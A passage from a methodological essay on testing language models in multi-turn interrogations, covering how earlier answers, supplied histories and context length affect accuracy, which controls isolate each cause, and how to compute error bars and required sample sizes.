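Designers of early multi-turn tests knew about the second problem. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave 21 models the same conversation histories, which GPT-4 had written and five annotators had approved, and scored only each model's newest reply. Sharing the histories made the comparison fair, but by the third turn every model had two good replies to imitate. Bai and colleagues therefore scored each conversation by its lowest-scoring turn, partly so that models couldn't gain by picking up the pattern. That limits the inflation, because the first reply has no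 example to copy, but it doesn't make the later scores a better measure of what a model can do unaided.

*KnowMT-Bench* provides a clearer case. It contains 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each following one to four related questions. The score combines the share of required facts an answer covers with the share of its statements that a reference answer supports. In live conversations, where the models wrote their own earlier answers, 12 of 13 models scored lower on the final question than when they were asked it alone. GPT-4o dropped only from 29.0 to 28.1, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 24.3 to 19.5.

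For 100 of the finance questions, Chen and colleagues wrote well-researched answers to the earlier questions and put them in the history of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The model then did better than it had in its own conversation, and also better than when it received the final question alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that conversation isn't harmful in itself and that a clean history can help. That is fair, but an examiner can't attribute the whole improvement to removing the model's mistakes, because the corrected history raised performance above what it was on the final question alone.

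This could have happened in at least two ways. A researched answer to a related question may contain facts that the final answer needs. The model may also have followed the example of the supplied answers, if they were more to the point than its own. It did use fewer words per correct fact, which helps its score because every statement that the reference answer doesn't support counts against the model.

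Exchanging histories between models had a similar effect. When Qwen-2.5-7B continued from answers written by GPT-4o, its accuracy improved. When GPT-4o continued from Qwen's answers, its own answers became longer and covered more of the facts, but also contradicted them much more often. When another model wrote the history, the score therefore reflects both that model and the one under test.

Whether a supplied history helps also depends on what the question requires. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) built 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. On three of their six task types, they compared 17 models under three conditions: continuing from the model's own earlier replies, from a fixed conversation written by GPT-5.5, and from only the user's side of that conversation.

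| What the task requires | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a detail mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keeping track of values that the user revises | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back until certain conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In one task of the first kind, a user mentions cat hair on the sofa early on, then dozens of turns later asks which flowers to buy. Lilies are toxic to cats, so a good answer has to take the cat into account. GPT-5.5's replies helped because they tended to turn such asides into explicit requirements, such as that plants must be safe for pets. When Ye and colleagues removed those replies, the benefit disappeared. In the second kind, the user changes prices or dates several times, and the models did just as well without any replies. Their own replies had evidently hurt them by repeating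 outdated values. In the third kind, the source of the history hardly mattered. The models tended to act too early whatever they had read, which suggests a habit rather than an effect of the conversation.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores show how misleading a supplied history can be. On the memory tasks, it scored 13.8 with its own replies in the history, 18.8 with only the user's messages and 54.3 with GPT-5.5's replies. Someone who saw only the last score would think the model was reasonably good at identifying important details, when GPT-5.5 had identified them for it. The results come from a single run with one judge, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large probably isn't noise.

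An examiner can detect such help by also asking the standalone question in a fresh context. If the model fails in the original conversation but succeeds both in a fresh context and with a corrected history, its earlier mistake probably caused the failure. If it also fails in a fresh context and succeeds only with the corrected history, the correction may have supplied what it was missing. Good answers in the history don't always help, though. GPT-5 did worse on follow-up medical questions with physicians' answers in its history than with its own.

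The same check applies to the model's correct answers. The model can fairly build on its own earlier correct answer, but if the examiner's fourth question mentioned the Sun's tides, a correct fifth answer may reflect that question more than the model's knowledge.

### Questions that no longer fit the answers

An edited history combines the questions from one conversation with the answers from another. If the model had explained the far-side bulge correctly, a real examiner would probably have asked about something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study has this limit, because their simulated user chose what to reveal next based on the original answers. Their results show how earlier answers affect the last one when the user's messages stay the same, but not how the whole conversation would have gone if the model had started better.

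In an interrogation, the mismatch can create a new confound. Suppose the examiner replaces the model's fourth answer with the correct one, that both bulges would remain on an Earth that didn't rotate, but the next message still begins "I doubt that." The examiner is now disputing a correct answer, and the model may give in. Fixed, neutral, standalone questions avoid most of this problem because they make sense whatever the model said before.

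The model may also react to an odd transcript. If four replies in a row are "Acknowledged", for example, it may continue the pattern and reply too briefly. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent confusion by telling the models that each placeholder stood for an answer already given. In a separate test, they replaced earlier replies with unrelated passages of text. GPT-5.2 answered one user's question and then apologised because its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text". It had taken the inserted passages for its own work, as the method requires, but it had also noticed that something was wrong. The exact form of the gap may matter less, since scores differed by less than two points when Ye and colleagues compared emptying the earlier replies with deleting them.

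The smallest edit is usually the most natural. In the tides interrogation, the examiner could keep the model's answers and change only the sentences that attribute the far-side bulge to the spin or draw conclusions from that claim, matching the model's style and length and adding nothing about the Sun. For comparison, the examiner would reword the same sentences in a second version of the transcript but leave them false. If the model usually gives the right answer about an Earth without a Moon after the correction, but not after the rewording, the false claim caused the error.

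## The effect of length alone

The length of an interrogation alone might lower a model's accuracy, even if all of its earlier answers are correct. This effect is real, but researchers have measured most of the large losses in small models or in contexts far longer than an ordinary interrogation.

### Why more text might get in the way

A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. It scores each piece of that text for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the relevant sentence has the score *s*\* and the other pieces have the scores *s*ⱼ, the sentence's share is

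*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ))

Each added token increases the total that attention is divided by, so the relevant sentence's share shrinks as the conversation grows. This is called context dilution. As an invented example, suppose the relevant sentence contributes 100 to the total and each unrelated token contributes 0.001. Ten thousand unrelated tokens then add only 10, and the sentence keeps 91% of the attention. One other sentence that looks equally relevant adds another 100 and cuts the share to less than half.

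The arithmetic is well established, and Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found the expected pattern in five small open models. The models had to look up a made-up fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a longer text. Over 126,473 trials, the attention left on the sentence containing the fact accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text hurt the model's performance, compared with 2 to 8% for length.

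The idea that lost attention causes the wrong answers is still conjecture. Liu measured attention without changing it, and in texts with no rival code, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. Looking up a code is also much simpler than reasoning about tides, so dilution may not explain failures of reasoning.

### From lost in the middle to context rot

Early work, most famously *Lost in the Middle* (2023), concentrated on where information appears in the text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, summarise its finding as models having the most trouble with evidence near the middle of a text and the least with evidence at either end. The neglect of middle turns in the sharded summaries fits this pattern.

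Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even on simple tasks. On its main lookup task, the position of the information made no notable difference. In a test closer to an interrogation, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the relevant extracts (about 300 tokens) or the whole history (about 113,000 tokens). Every model did better with the extracts. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure.

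A model given the whole history has to find the relevant passages before it can use them, so this test doesn't isolate length. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result because it works on retrieval software, which selects material for a model to read, but it has published its code.

### When the model can find the facts

Du and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that models do worse on long inputs because they fail to find the relevant information. They put the information needed for a problem first, then filler, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

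The filler in that test was a collection of essays. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler, which hides it from the model's attention but leaves a gap of the same length. With 30,000 masked tokens, two small models still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. Diluted attention can't explain that loss, because masked tokens receive no attention.

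Liu objects that models are never trained on such gaps. In the lookup task with 32,000 tokens, a small Qwen model found the right code 96 to 99% of the time when neutral filler was visible and 48 to 54% of the time when the same filler was masked. Blank space is also a poor control. On general-knowledge questions with about 4,000 tokens of context, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% after neutral text, 53.9% after masked text and 36.0% after blank space.

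Two of the three kinds of filler Du and colleagues used therefore probably exaggerate the effect of length. Their result with essays is harder to dismiss, because Liu tested longer stretches of visible neutral text only on lookup tasks.

The best evidence for larger and newer models comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which gave five reasoning models complete problems from mathematical olympiads and graduate-level science. Each problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, or as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

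| Model | Olympiad: alone | After Shakespeare | After one problem | Science: alone | After Shakespeare | After one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 57.6 | 72.5 |

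With 400 olympiad problems and fewer science problems, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. But all the differences are losses, and some are large.

The models reasoned less with Shakespeare's plays in the context, though the plays didn't seem to confuse them. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, a model at most noted that the plays were irrelevant and moved on. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B did 12% less reasoning than usual before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it, so it was checking its work less. In the two models that the researchers examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, where checking matters most.

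A few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Prompting a model to check its work helps only slightly if the unrelated text stays in the context. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning on the olympiad problems, its score rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text in the context and to 71.8% with it removed.

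### Padding the placeholders

Replacing earlier answers with "Acknowledged" also shortens the history. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Li and colleagues padded each placeholder by repeating "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the answer it replaced. They chose 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and task, before seeing any padded results. Of these, 264 gave usable results in all three conditions.

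| Earlier answers replaced with | Change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short placeholders | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| Placeholders padded to the original length | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |
| Difference (padded minus short) | −0.001 | −0.039 to 0.035 |

The padded placeholders helped as much as the short ones, so the gain came from removing the content of the answers. The last row also directly estimates the effect of length, since the two histories differed only in the amount of padding. The estimate is almost zero, but the interval includes a loss of up to 0.04, which would be more than half of the gain.

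The test covers only short histories. The researchers replaced just under five answers per conversation on average and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens, so the padding rarely exceeded 5,000 tokens by much. This makes the test less useful for studying long documents, but the padding is about as long as an interrogation.

### Twelve facts over 200 turns

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, expected much longer conversations to make models forget. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model twelve facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name. Every later message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it contradicting the facts, and either a request for a short summary or a question that depended on the facts.

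DeepSeek still had all twelve right at turn 200. GPT-4o had made no mistakes by turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. When a message tried to change the project's name from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

This is good evidence that models can still recall simple facts after a long conversation, but the test was easier than it looks. The models often restated the facts in their summaries, so a recent copy was usually available. Ma and Liu also assumed, without checking, that DeepSeek could process the whole conversation. If the opening had been cut off, the summaries alone could have preserved the facts. And the models only had to repeat what they had been told, whereas an examiner asks them to work something out.

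Newer models are even better at finding information in long contexts. Simon Willison reported on his blog in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test in contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in contexts of up to a million. The test measures how well a model picks out one of several similar items. A wrong answer from such a model is therefore unlikely to come from failing to find an earlier statement, though the test doesn't measure whether the model reasons as carefully as it would in a fresh context.

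### How long is an interrogation?

Suppose that each question has 40 words and each answer 300, and that a token is about three quarters of a word. At the tenth question, the model's input contains ten questions and nine answers, which total 3,100 words, or about 4,100 tokens. At the fifth question, the input is about 1,900 tokens. If the answers have 550 words, as GPT-4o's did when Ma and Liu asked it for a detailed explanation of quantum mechanics, the input at the tenth question is about 7,100 tokens.

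*VeriWorld* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, added 750 words of irrelevant prose to the input of ten models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) used much longer inputs, comparing 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Text in the context | Tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prose, ten models (*VeriWorld*) | About 1,000 added | At most one success more or fewer in about 20 attempts |
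| Essays, Mistral 7B on school arithmetic (Du and colleagues) | 3,750 added | Loss of 21 points |
| Padded placeholders, five models (Li and colleagues) | Mostly under 5,000 | None detected |
| Blank space, GPT-4o on four tasks (Du and colleagues) | 7,500 added | Loss of 0 to 7 points |
| Shakespeare, five reasoning models (Rodionov and colleagues) | 64,000 added | Loss of 0 to 21 points |
| Documents, 26 models (*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*) | 128,000 instead of 32,000 | Median loss of 10 points |

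Length alone is unlikely to lower a large model's accuracy by more than a few points in a ten-question interrogation. The largest models that Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. If accuracy falls by 30 points over ten questions, the examiner should look first at the difficulty of the questions, the pushback and the model's earlier mistakes.

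Length becomes a plausible cause of degradation when the examiner has pasted in documents, since one long report can be many times longer than the rest of the conversation. It also matters after dozens of turns, since sixty turns come to about 27,000 tokens at the rate assumed above. *FronTalk* (2026) reports that in coding conversations that could exceed 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well. Claude did better when given less of the context, but still much worse than on single turns, so length was only part of the problem.

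Results from small models are suspect even in short interrogations, as Mistral's loss on arithmetic shows. Reasoning models' answers to hard questions are also suspect, though less obviously. Kimi K2 Thinking lost 8 points on science after a single unrelated problem, more than twice its loss after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Length alone can hardly explain this loss, and the presence of an earlier exchange may have led the model to answer the next question less carefully.

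### The filler control

An examiner can measure the effect of length on a particular model and question by replacing the real history with unrelated text of equal length, then asking the standalone question in the same words. If the model does as well as in a fresh context, length isn't responsible for its failure in the interrogation. If it does as badly as in the interrogation, length or the mere presence of a conversation is enough to explain the failure, regardless of what the earlier answers were. Results will often fall between the two.

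The best filler is a conversation on another subject with the same number of turns and about as many tokens. A single block of text would change the form of the history as well as its content, and Kimi's results show that the form can matter more than the length. The answers should be correct, because a history full of errors could cause self-conditioning, and the questions should be neutral. For the tides interrogation, ten questions about pruning fruit trees would work.

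Repeating a sentence until the length is right is easier but risky. In *VeriWorld*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 20 attempts after 750 words of ordinary prose but in only 7 after 750 words of repetitive filler. The repetition had little effect on most of the other models, so an examiner can't predict which ones it will affect. Blank space has the same drawback, as the small Qwen model's drop to 36% shows.

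Filler on a related topic doesn't isolate the effect of length, though it may seem a fairer match for the real history, because its statements can interfere with the answer or supply it. In Chroma's experiments, the models had to find the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate. Adding one similar sentence, for example about advice from a professor, lowered accuracy. In Liu's lookup task, the models found the code for the river 97 to 100% of the time when the rest of the text gave codes only for other things, but 25 to 52% of the time when it also gave the river a second code.

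Filler from the same field as the question does no harm in itself. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical proofs before the olympiad problems, the scores of the two models they tested changed by half a point or less. The proofs presumably contained little that was relevant to the particular problems. But 4,000 tokens about tides will almost certainly mention the Sun, the far-side bulge or the Earth's rotation. If the model then fails, a competing statement may have misled it, and if it succeeds, it may have found the answer in the filler.

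## Running an interrogation with controls, and working out the result

Each control described so far tests for one cause of failure. Running several of them on the same questions also shows roughly how much each cause contributed. This works because an examiner can return a model to any point in a conversation with no trace of its last attempt. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. A human candidate's second answer to a question is therefore never independent of the first.

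### Preparing the questions

The examiner first chooses the topics, each a single thing to explain, such as why most coasts have two high tides a day. Before seeing any answers, they write an opening question, follow-ups and a marking scheme for each topic.

When an interviewer writes follow-up questions during the interview, two models can get different questions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o interview a copy of itself and a small, weaker Qwen model on the same 80 tasks. GPT-4o asked its copy 54 questions that depended on the previous answer, but asked Qwen only 44 such questions. If Qwen scores lower, the different questions may be part of the reason.

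An examiner who wants more probing questions can hold an exploratory interview, pick the best follow-ups from it and use those in the real test. The exploratory answers shouldn't count towards the result. The model will have got some questions wrong only by chance, and it will probably do better on those next time in any condition.

Each follow-up also needs a standalone version, and the cleanest plan is to use that wording in every condition.

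Hypothetical conditions that the examiner sets and later drops need special care. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks whose details arrived over several turns. In one version, the user suggested a change, such as buying two bags of something instead of four, and then rejected it. The right answer stayed the same, but average accuracy was 47%, compared with 55% when the user had never mentioned the change. The rejected suggestion lowered accuracy almost as much when the whole exchange was in a single message. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treated the change as still in force because the user had mentioned it. Similarly, if an examiner asks about an Earth that doesn't rotate and then moves on, the model may answer later questions as if the Earth still didn't rotate.

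### One long chain or several branches

In a chain, the examiner asks all the follow-ups in one conversation, so the model reads its first four answers before it gives the fifth. In a branching design, the examiner saves the conversation after the opening explanation and asks each follow-up separately from that point. With a developer API, the examiner only has to send the same saved history with a different last message each time.

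In the tides interrogation, the question about an Earth without a Moon came at the end of a chain in which the model had repeated its claim about the spin. On a branch, that claim would appear in the context only once, in the model's opening explanation. If the model usually answers correctly on the branch but not at the end of the chain, something in the turns between causes the failure. If it also fails on the branch but succeeds in a fresh context, the opening exchange alone is enough to cause the failure.

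Branches are better for finding out what a model knows about several aspects of a subject, because every follow-up has the same short history and a badly worded second question can't affect the third answer. In a chain, the model can make its fifth answer agree with its third because the third is in its context. Separate branches prevent this, so if the model says on one branch that the far-side bulge depends on the Earth's spin, and on another that the bulge would survive without it, it probably has no firm view. All the branches share one opening explanation, though, and mistakes on different branches may have a single cause, so it helps to repeat the test with newly generated explanations.

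Only a chain of questions in one conversation can test behavior that develops over several turns, such as whether a model corrects itself, holds a position under repeated pressure, or follows an argument in which each step depends on the one before. A chain also resembles how people use models, so it suits an examiner who wants to know whether a model stays reliable through a long consultation.

Even harmless turns can affect accuracy in a chain. In another version of the tasks, at the same point, Chen and colleagues inserted two questions that only clarified a requirement. Average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 51.0%, but results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 88% to 58% on code and rose from 42% to 46% on database queries.

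*Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, a 2025 comparison of the two designs on 30 programming problems, lists in advance the ideas from earlier digressions that should not distract from the final answer. The examiner could take the same precaution with the tides by noting beforehand that any mention of spin in the answer about the Moon would point to the earlier claim.

### Choosing the conditions and running them

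The full version asks the last follow-up in a fresh context, after filler, after the real questions with correct answers, and in the live interrogation. On a small budget, the live and fresh conditions are enough. Comparing them gives the conversation effect, which is how much the conversation lowered accuracy, but doesn't explain why. An examiner can run both in an ordinary chat app if any memory of past chats is turned off.

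Most of the work in adding the other conditions is writing. With 40 topics and five turns before the last follow-up, the examiner needs 200 correct answers in the model's own style. It therefore makes sense to start with two conditions and add the rest only if the conversation effect is large. The examiner should add them for all the topics, not just those with the largest effects, because those effects are partly due to chance.

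Each condition needs several runs, but each live run means repeating the whole conversation, so five runs are a reasonable compromise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeats help on a test whose questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

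Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeats. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can make results less precise. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so the score depends more on which questions the examiner chose.

The examiner should mix the conditions in random order over the same few days and keep all settings the same, including how long the model may reason. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. If all the live runs come from March and all the controls from May, the examiner may be comparing two models. The examiner also needs a rule for technical failures. Li and colleagues treated incomplete requests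 as missing data, not as wrong answers, which is sensible because long conversations give requests more chances to fail.

### Marking without knowing the condition

A marker who expects the live answers to be worse may mark them down. The examiner should therefore collect the answers to each follow-up from all conditions, shuffle them and remove anything that identifies their source.

Phrases such as "as I said above" show that an answer is live. A live answer may also lose marks for not repeating an earlier point. One solution is to have the model end every answer with a short conclusion that makes sense by itself, and to mark only that. Handa and Azad similarly scored only the text after "Answer:".

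Tannenbaum showed an AI judge three answers at a time, labelled A, B and C, and randomized which condition got which label. The judge later marked 48 cases again with the answers in a different order, and reached the same verdict on the main comparison in 92% of them. This consistency check takes little work, but it can't detect errors the judge makes both times, such as those caused by misunderstanding tides.

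The same judge should mark every condition. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in how harshly AI judges mark accounted for more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a two-turn test, under its default settings. If a judge is equally harsh in every condition, its harshness cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Kaplan, who compared models before and after extra training, found that most of the remaining noise came from the tested models, not the judge.

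Random marking errors make every effect look smaller instead of cancelling out. If a judge mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers, a true effect of 18 points appears as about 14. That error rate is realistic, since Kim and colleagues put GPT-4o's accuracy as an interviewer at about 90%.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors ignoring such choices were 53 to 70% too small in two applications. A second judge should mark at least a sample to check whether the conversation effect still appears.

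### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An examiner prepares 40 topics, each with an opening question and five follow-ups. Running every condition five times gives 200 answers per condition. The fresh and filler conditions use standalone wording. The other two conditions use the follow-ups as the examiner would naturally ask them, with phrases such as "that bulge".

| Question and condition | Right answers out of 200 | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Suggested cause |
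|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | 180 | 90 | – | – |
| Fifth follow-up, fresh context | 152 | 76 | −14 | Difficulty |
| Fifth follow-up, after filler | 148 | 74 | −2 | Length |
| Fifth follow-up, correct earlier answers | 144 | 72 | −2 | Conversational wording and format |
| Fifth follow-up, live | 116 | 58 | −14 | The model's own earlier answers |

Accuracy falls by 32 points from the opening question to the fifth follow-up. The harder question accounts for 14 of those points, which are lost even when the model is asked the fifth follow-up with no prior conversation. The conversation accounts for the other 18, since accuracy on that follow-up is 76% without the conversation and 58% with it. Most of this second loss disappears when correct answers replace the model's own. Without controls, an examiner might attribute the whole drop to shallow understanding or to the conversation.

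A branch that asks the fifth follow-up straight after the opening explanation would show how much of the 18-point difference comes from the opening exchange. If the model got 68% in that branch, the opening exchange would account for 8 points and the later turns for 10.

The last two figures in the table depend on what the correct answers contain. Suppose they include the fact that the Sun also raises tides, which the model needs for its fifth answer, and that without this help it would have scored 66% instead of 72%. Wording and format would then lower the score by 8 points (74 minus 66), and the model's own answers would lower it by another 8 (66 minus 58). The leaked fact would have made the model's mistakes look almost twice as harmful as they were, and hidden most of the effect of wording and format. It wouldn't change the conversation effect, because neither the fresh nor the live condition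 uses the correct answers.

To look for leaks, the examiner can paste the correct earlier answers above the standalone question in a fresh context, as background notes. If accuracy rises well above 76%, the notes contain information that helps answer the question.

### Why the order of comparison matters

Even without leaks, the size of each share depends on the order in which the examiner makes the changes. The example adds the model's own mistakes last, when the context already contains a conversation. The same mistakes might have a larger or smaller effect if the examiner added them first, for example as notes above a single question.

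Chen and colleagues give figures that show how large the difference can be. These are for Llama 3.1 8B on database queries:

| Accuracy (%) | Task in one message | Task over several turns | Cost of several turns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejected suggestion | 79.4 | 22.4 | 57.0 |
| With a rejected suggestion | 43.9 | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Cost of the suggestion (points) | 35.5 | 2.8 | – |

Accuracy falls by about 60 points from the best condition to the worst. An examiner who first spreads the task over several turns and then adds the rejected suggestion will attribute 57 points to the turns and 3 to the suggestion. In the opposite order, the suggestion accounts for 36 and the turns for 24. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because either problem alone lowers accuracy a lot, which leaves less accuracy to lose when the other is added.

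The order doesn't always matter this much. Averaged over the eight models and four kinds of task, the rejected suggestion lowered scores by 7.5 points in one message and 8.1 over several turns. But an examiner can't know how much the order matters without testing both orders. An examiner who tests only one should choose it in advance and report it with the results. The conversation effect doesn't depend on the order because it compares only two conditions.

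### Which failures the conversation caused

Averages don't show which failures the conversation caused. For that, the examiner pairs each live answer with a fresh-context answer to the same question. In the invented example, every 100 pairs look like this:

| | Right in fresh context | Wrong in fresh context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right live | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Wrong live | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

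Of the 42 live failures, 22 (52%) disappear in a fresh context. Some of these would have disappeared on any second attempt, so the examiner can't attribute all 22 to the conversation. The examiner can find out how many by rerunning the live interrogation with nothing changed, which is the live rerun control. An examiner who has already done five live runs can compare each run with the others instead.

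Suppose 30% of the live failures vanish on a rerun. Then only the excess of 22 percentage points, or about 9 of the 42 failures, is due to the context.

That seems too few, since the conversation effect is 18 answers in every 100. The rest of the effect is in the questions that the model got right the first time:

| First live attempt | Right on a live rerun | Right in a fresh context | Difference |
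|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (42) | 13 | 22 | 9 |
| Right (58) | 45 | 54 | 9 |
| All (100) | 58 | 76 | 18 |

Overall accuracy on a live rerun should again be about 58%, so if 13 of the wrong answers become right, about 13 of the right ones must become wrong. Some of the model's first successes were therefore lucky, and in a fresh context it would have been more likely to answer those questions correctly. An examiner who retries only the failures misses half of the conversation effect in this example.

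Live reruns also test the procedure. Kaplan recommends a null test, in which two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions should differ only by chance. If the first and second halves of the live runs differ by 15 points, something has changed that the examiner didn't intend, and the other comparisons are suspect too.

Classifying a single question takes more runs than most examiners expect. Suppose a model gets a question right in one of five live runs and in all five fresh ones. If the context made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so one or two of 40 topics could show it by luck. Two correct live runs against four correct fresh ones could easily happen by chance. An examiner who wants to show that the conversation caused a particular failure should run that question again, perhaps 20 times live and 20 times fresh, and discard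 the runs that drew attention to it.

### How many topics are enough

The 18-point effect is an estimate from 40 topics, and another 40 would give a somewhat different figure. To find out how different, the examiner works out the conversation effect for each topic separately. It might be 60 points for tides and −20 for inflation. If the standard deviation of these differences, a measure of their spread, is 0.30 on a scale where 1 is 100 points, the standard error of the average is

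0.30 / √40 = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The true value should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate, which gives a range from 9 to 27 points. The conversation effect is therefore clear. If the differences for length have the same spread, the 2-point loss could be anything from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 11. It would be wrong to report that length had no effect, but the examiner can report that it probably cost no more than 11 points.

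A standard error of one point would require (0.30 / 0.01)² = 900 topics. Even then, a true effect of 2 points would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about half the time. Miller gives a formula for planning such tests. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*, the number of topics is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the topic differences. For *s* = 0.30:

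| True effect (points) | Topics needed |
|---|---|
| 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 5 | 283 |
| 2 | About 1,770 |

Most examiners can use a small interrogation to find out whether the conversation as a whole matters, but not to work out how much of a difference of a few points comes from length and how much from wording.

An examiner has to compare live and fresh-context answers on the same topic. If the examiner asks about 40 topics live and a different 40 in fresh contexts, differences in difficulty between the two sets add to the noise. In Wang's example, a test of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 percentage points for a clear result if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging over repeated answers, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

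Adding topics usually reduces the standard error more than adding further repeats. With a single run per condition, the spread in the example would be 0.48, because each topic could score only 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error would be 7.5 points. Five runs reduce the standard error to 4.7 points. Ten runs would reduce it only to about 4.3, while keeping five runs and doubling the topics to 80 would reduce it to 3.4.

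Treating the 200 pairs of answers as independent also gives a standard error of 3.4 points, but this one is wrong because answers about the same topic are correlated. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes such paired and grouped comparisons from ordinary test results.

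With few topics, the two-standard-errors rule gives intervals that are slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small tests and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case, a model gets 40 out of 40 and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, gives a range from 91 to 100%. An effect of almost four standard errors, like the one in the example, would still differ clearly from zero after any such correction, but an effect that only just differs from zero might not.

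### Checking someone else's interrogation

These questions are roughly in order of how much a missing answer weakens a claim that the model was only reciting.

1. How accurate was the model on the same follow-ups in fresh contexts?
2. How often did the same failure recur when the examiner repeated the whole conversation? If the evidence is one striking transcript, how many did the examiner produce before choosing it?
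3. Do several of the failures follow from one early mistake?
4. Could a colleague who hasn't read the transcript understand each failed question, including which hypothetical conditions still applied?
5. Did the examiner express doubt before the failures? If so, did they also challenge right answers?
6. Did the examiner write the follow-ups in advance, or in response to weak answers?
7. If someone replaced the model's earlier answers, who wrote the new ones, and do they contain anything that the next answer needs?
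8. Did the marker know which answers came from the live conversation, and did the same marker judge every condition?
9. Do the error bars treat the topic as the unit, or every answer?
10. Which version of the model did the examiner use, with what settings, and did all the conditions run at about the same time?
11. If the write-up reports no effect of length or wording, how large an effect could the test have missed?

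## Whether a failure that appears only in conversation counts against understanding

In the worked example, the model got 22 of every 100 follow-ups wrong in the interrogation and right in a fresh context. Some of those failures were due to chance, but suppose that on a few questions the model always answers correctly in a fresh context and fails in conversation, however often the examiner repeats the test. More runs won't settle whether this counts against its understanding of tides, because that depends on what understanding includes.

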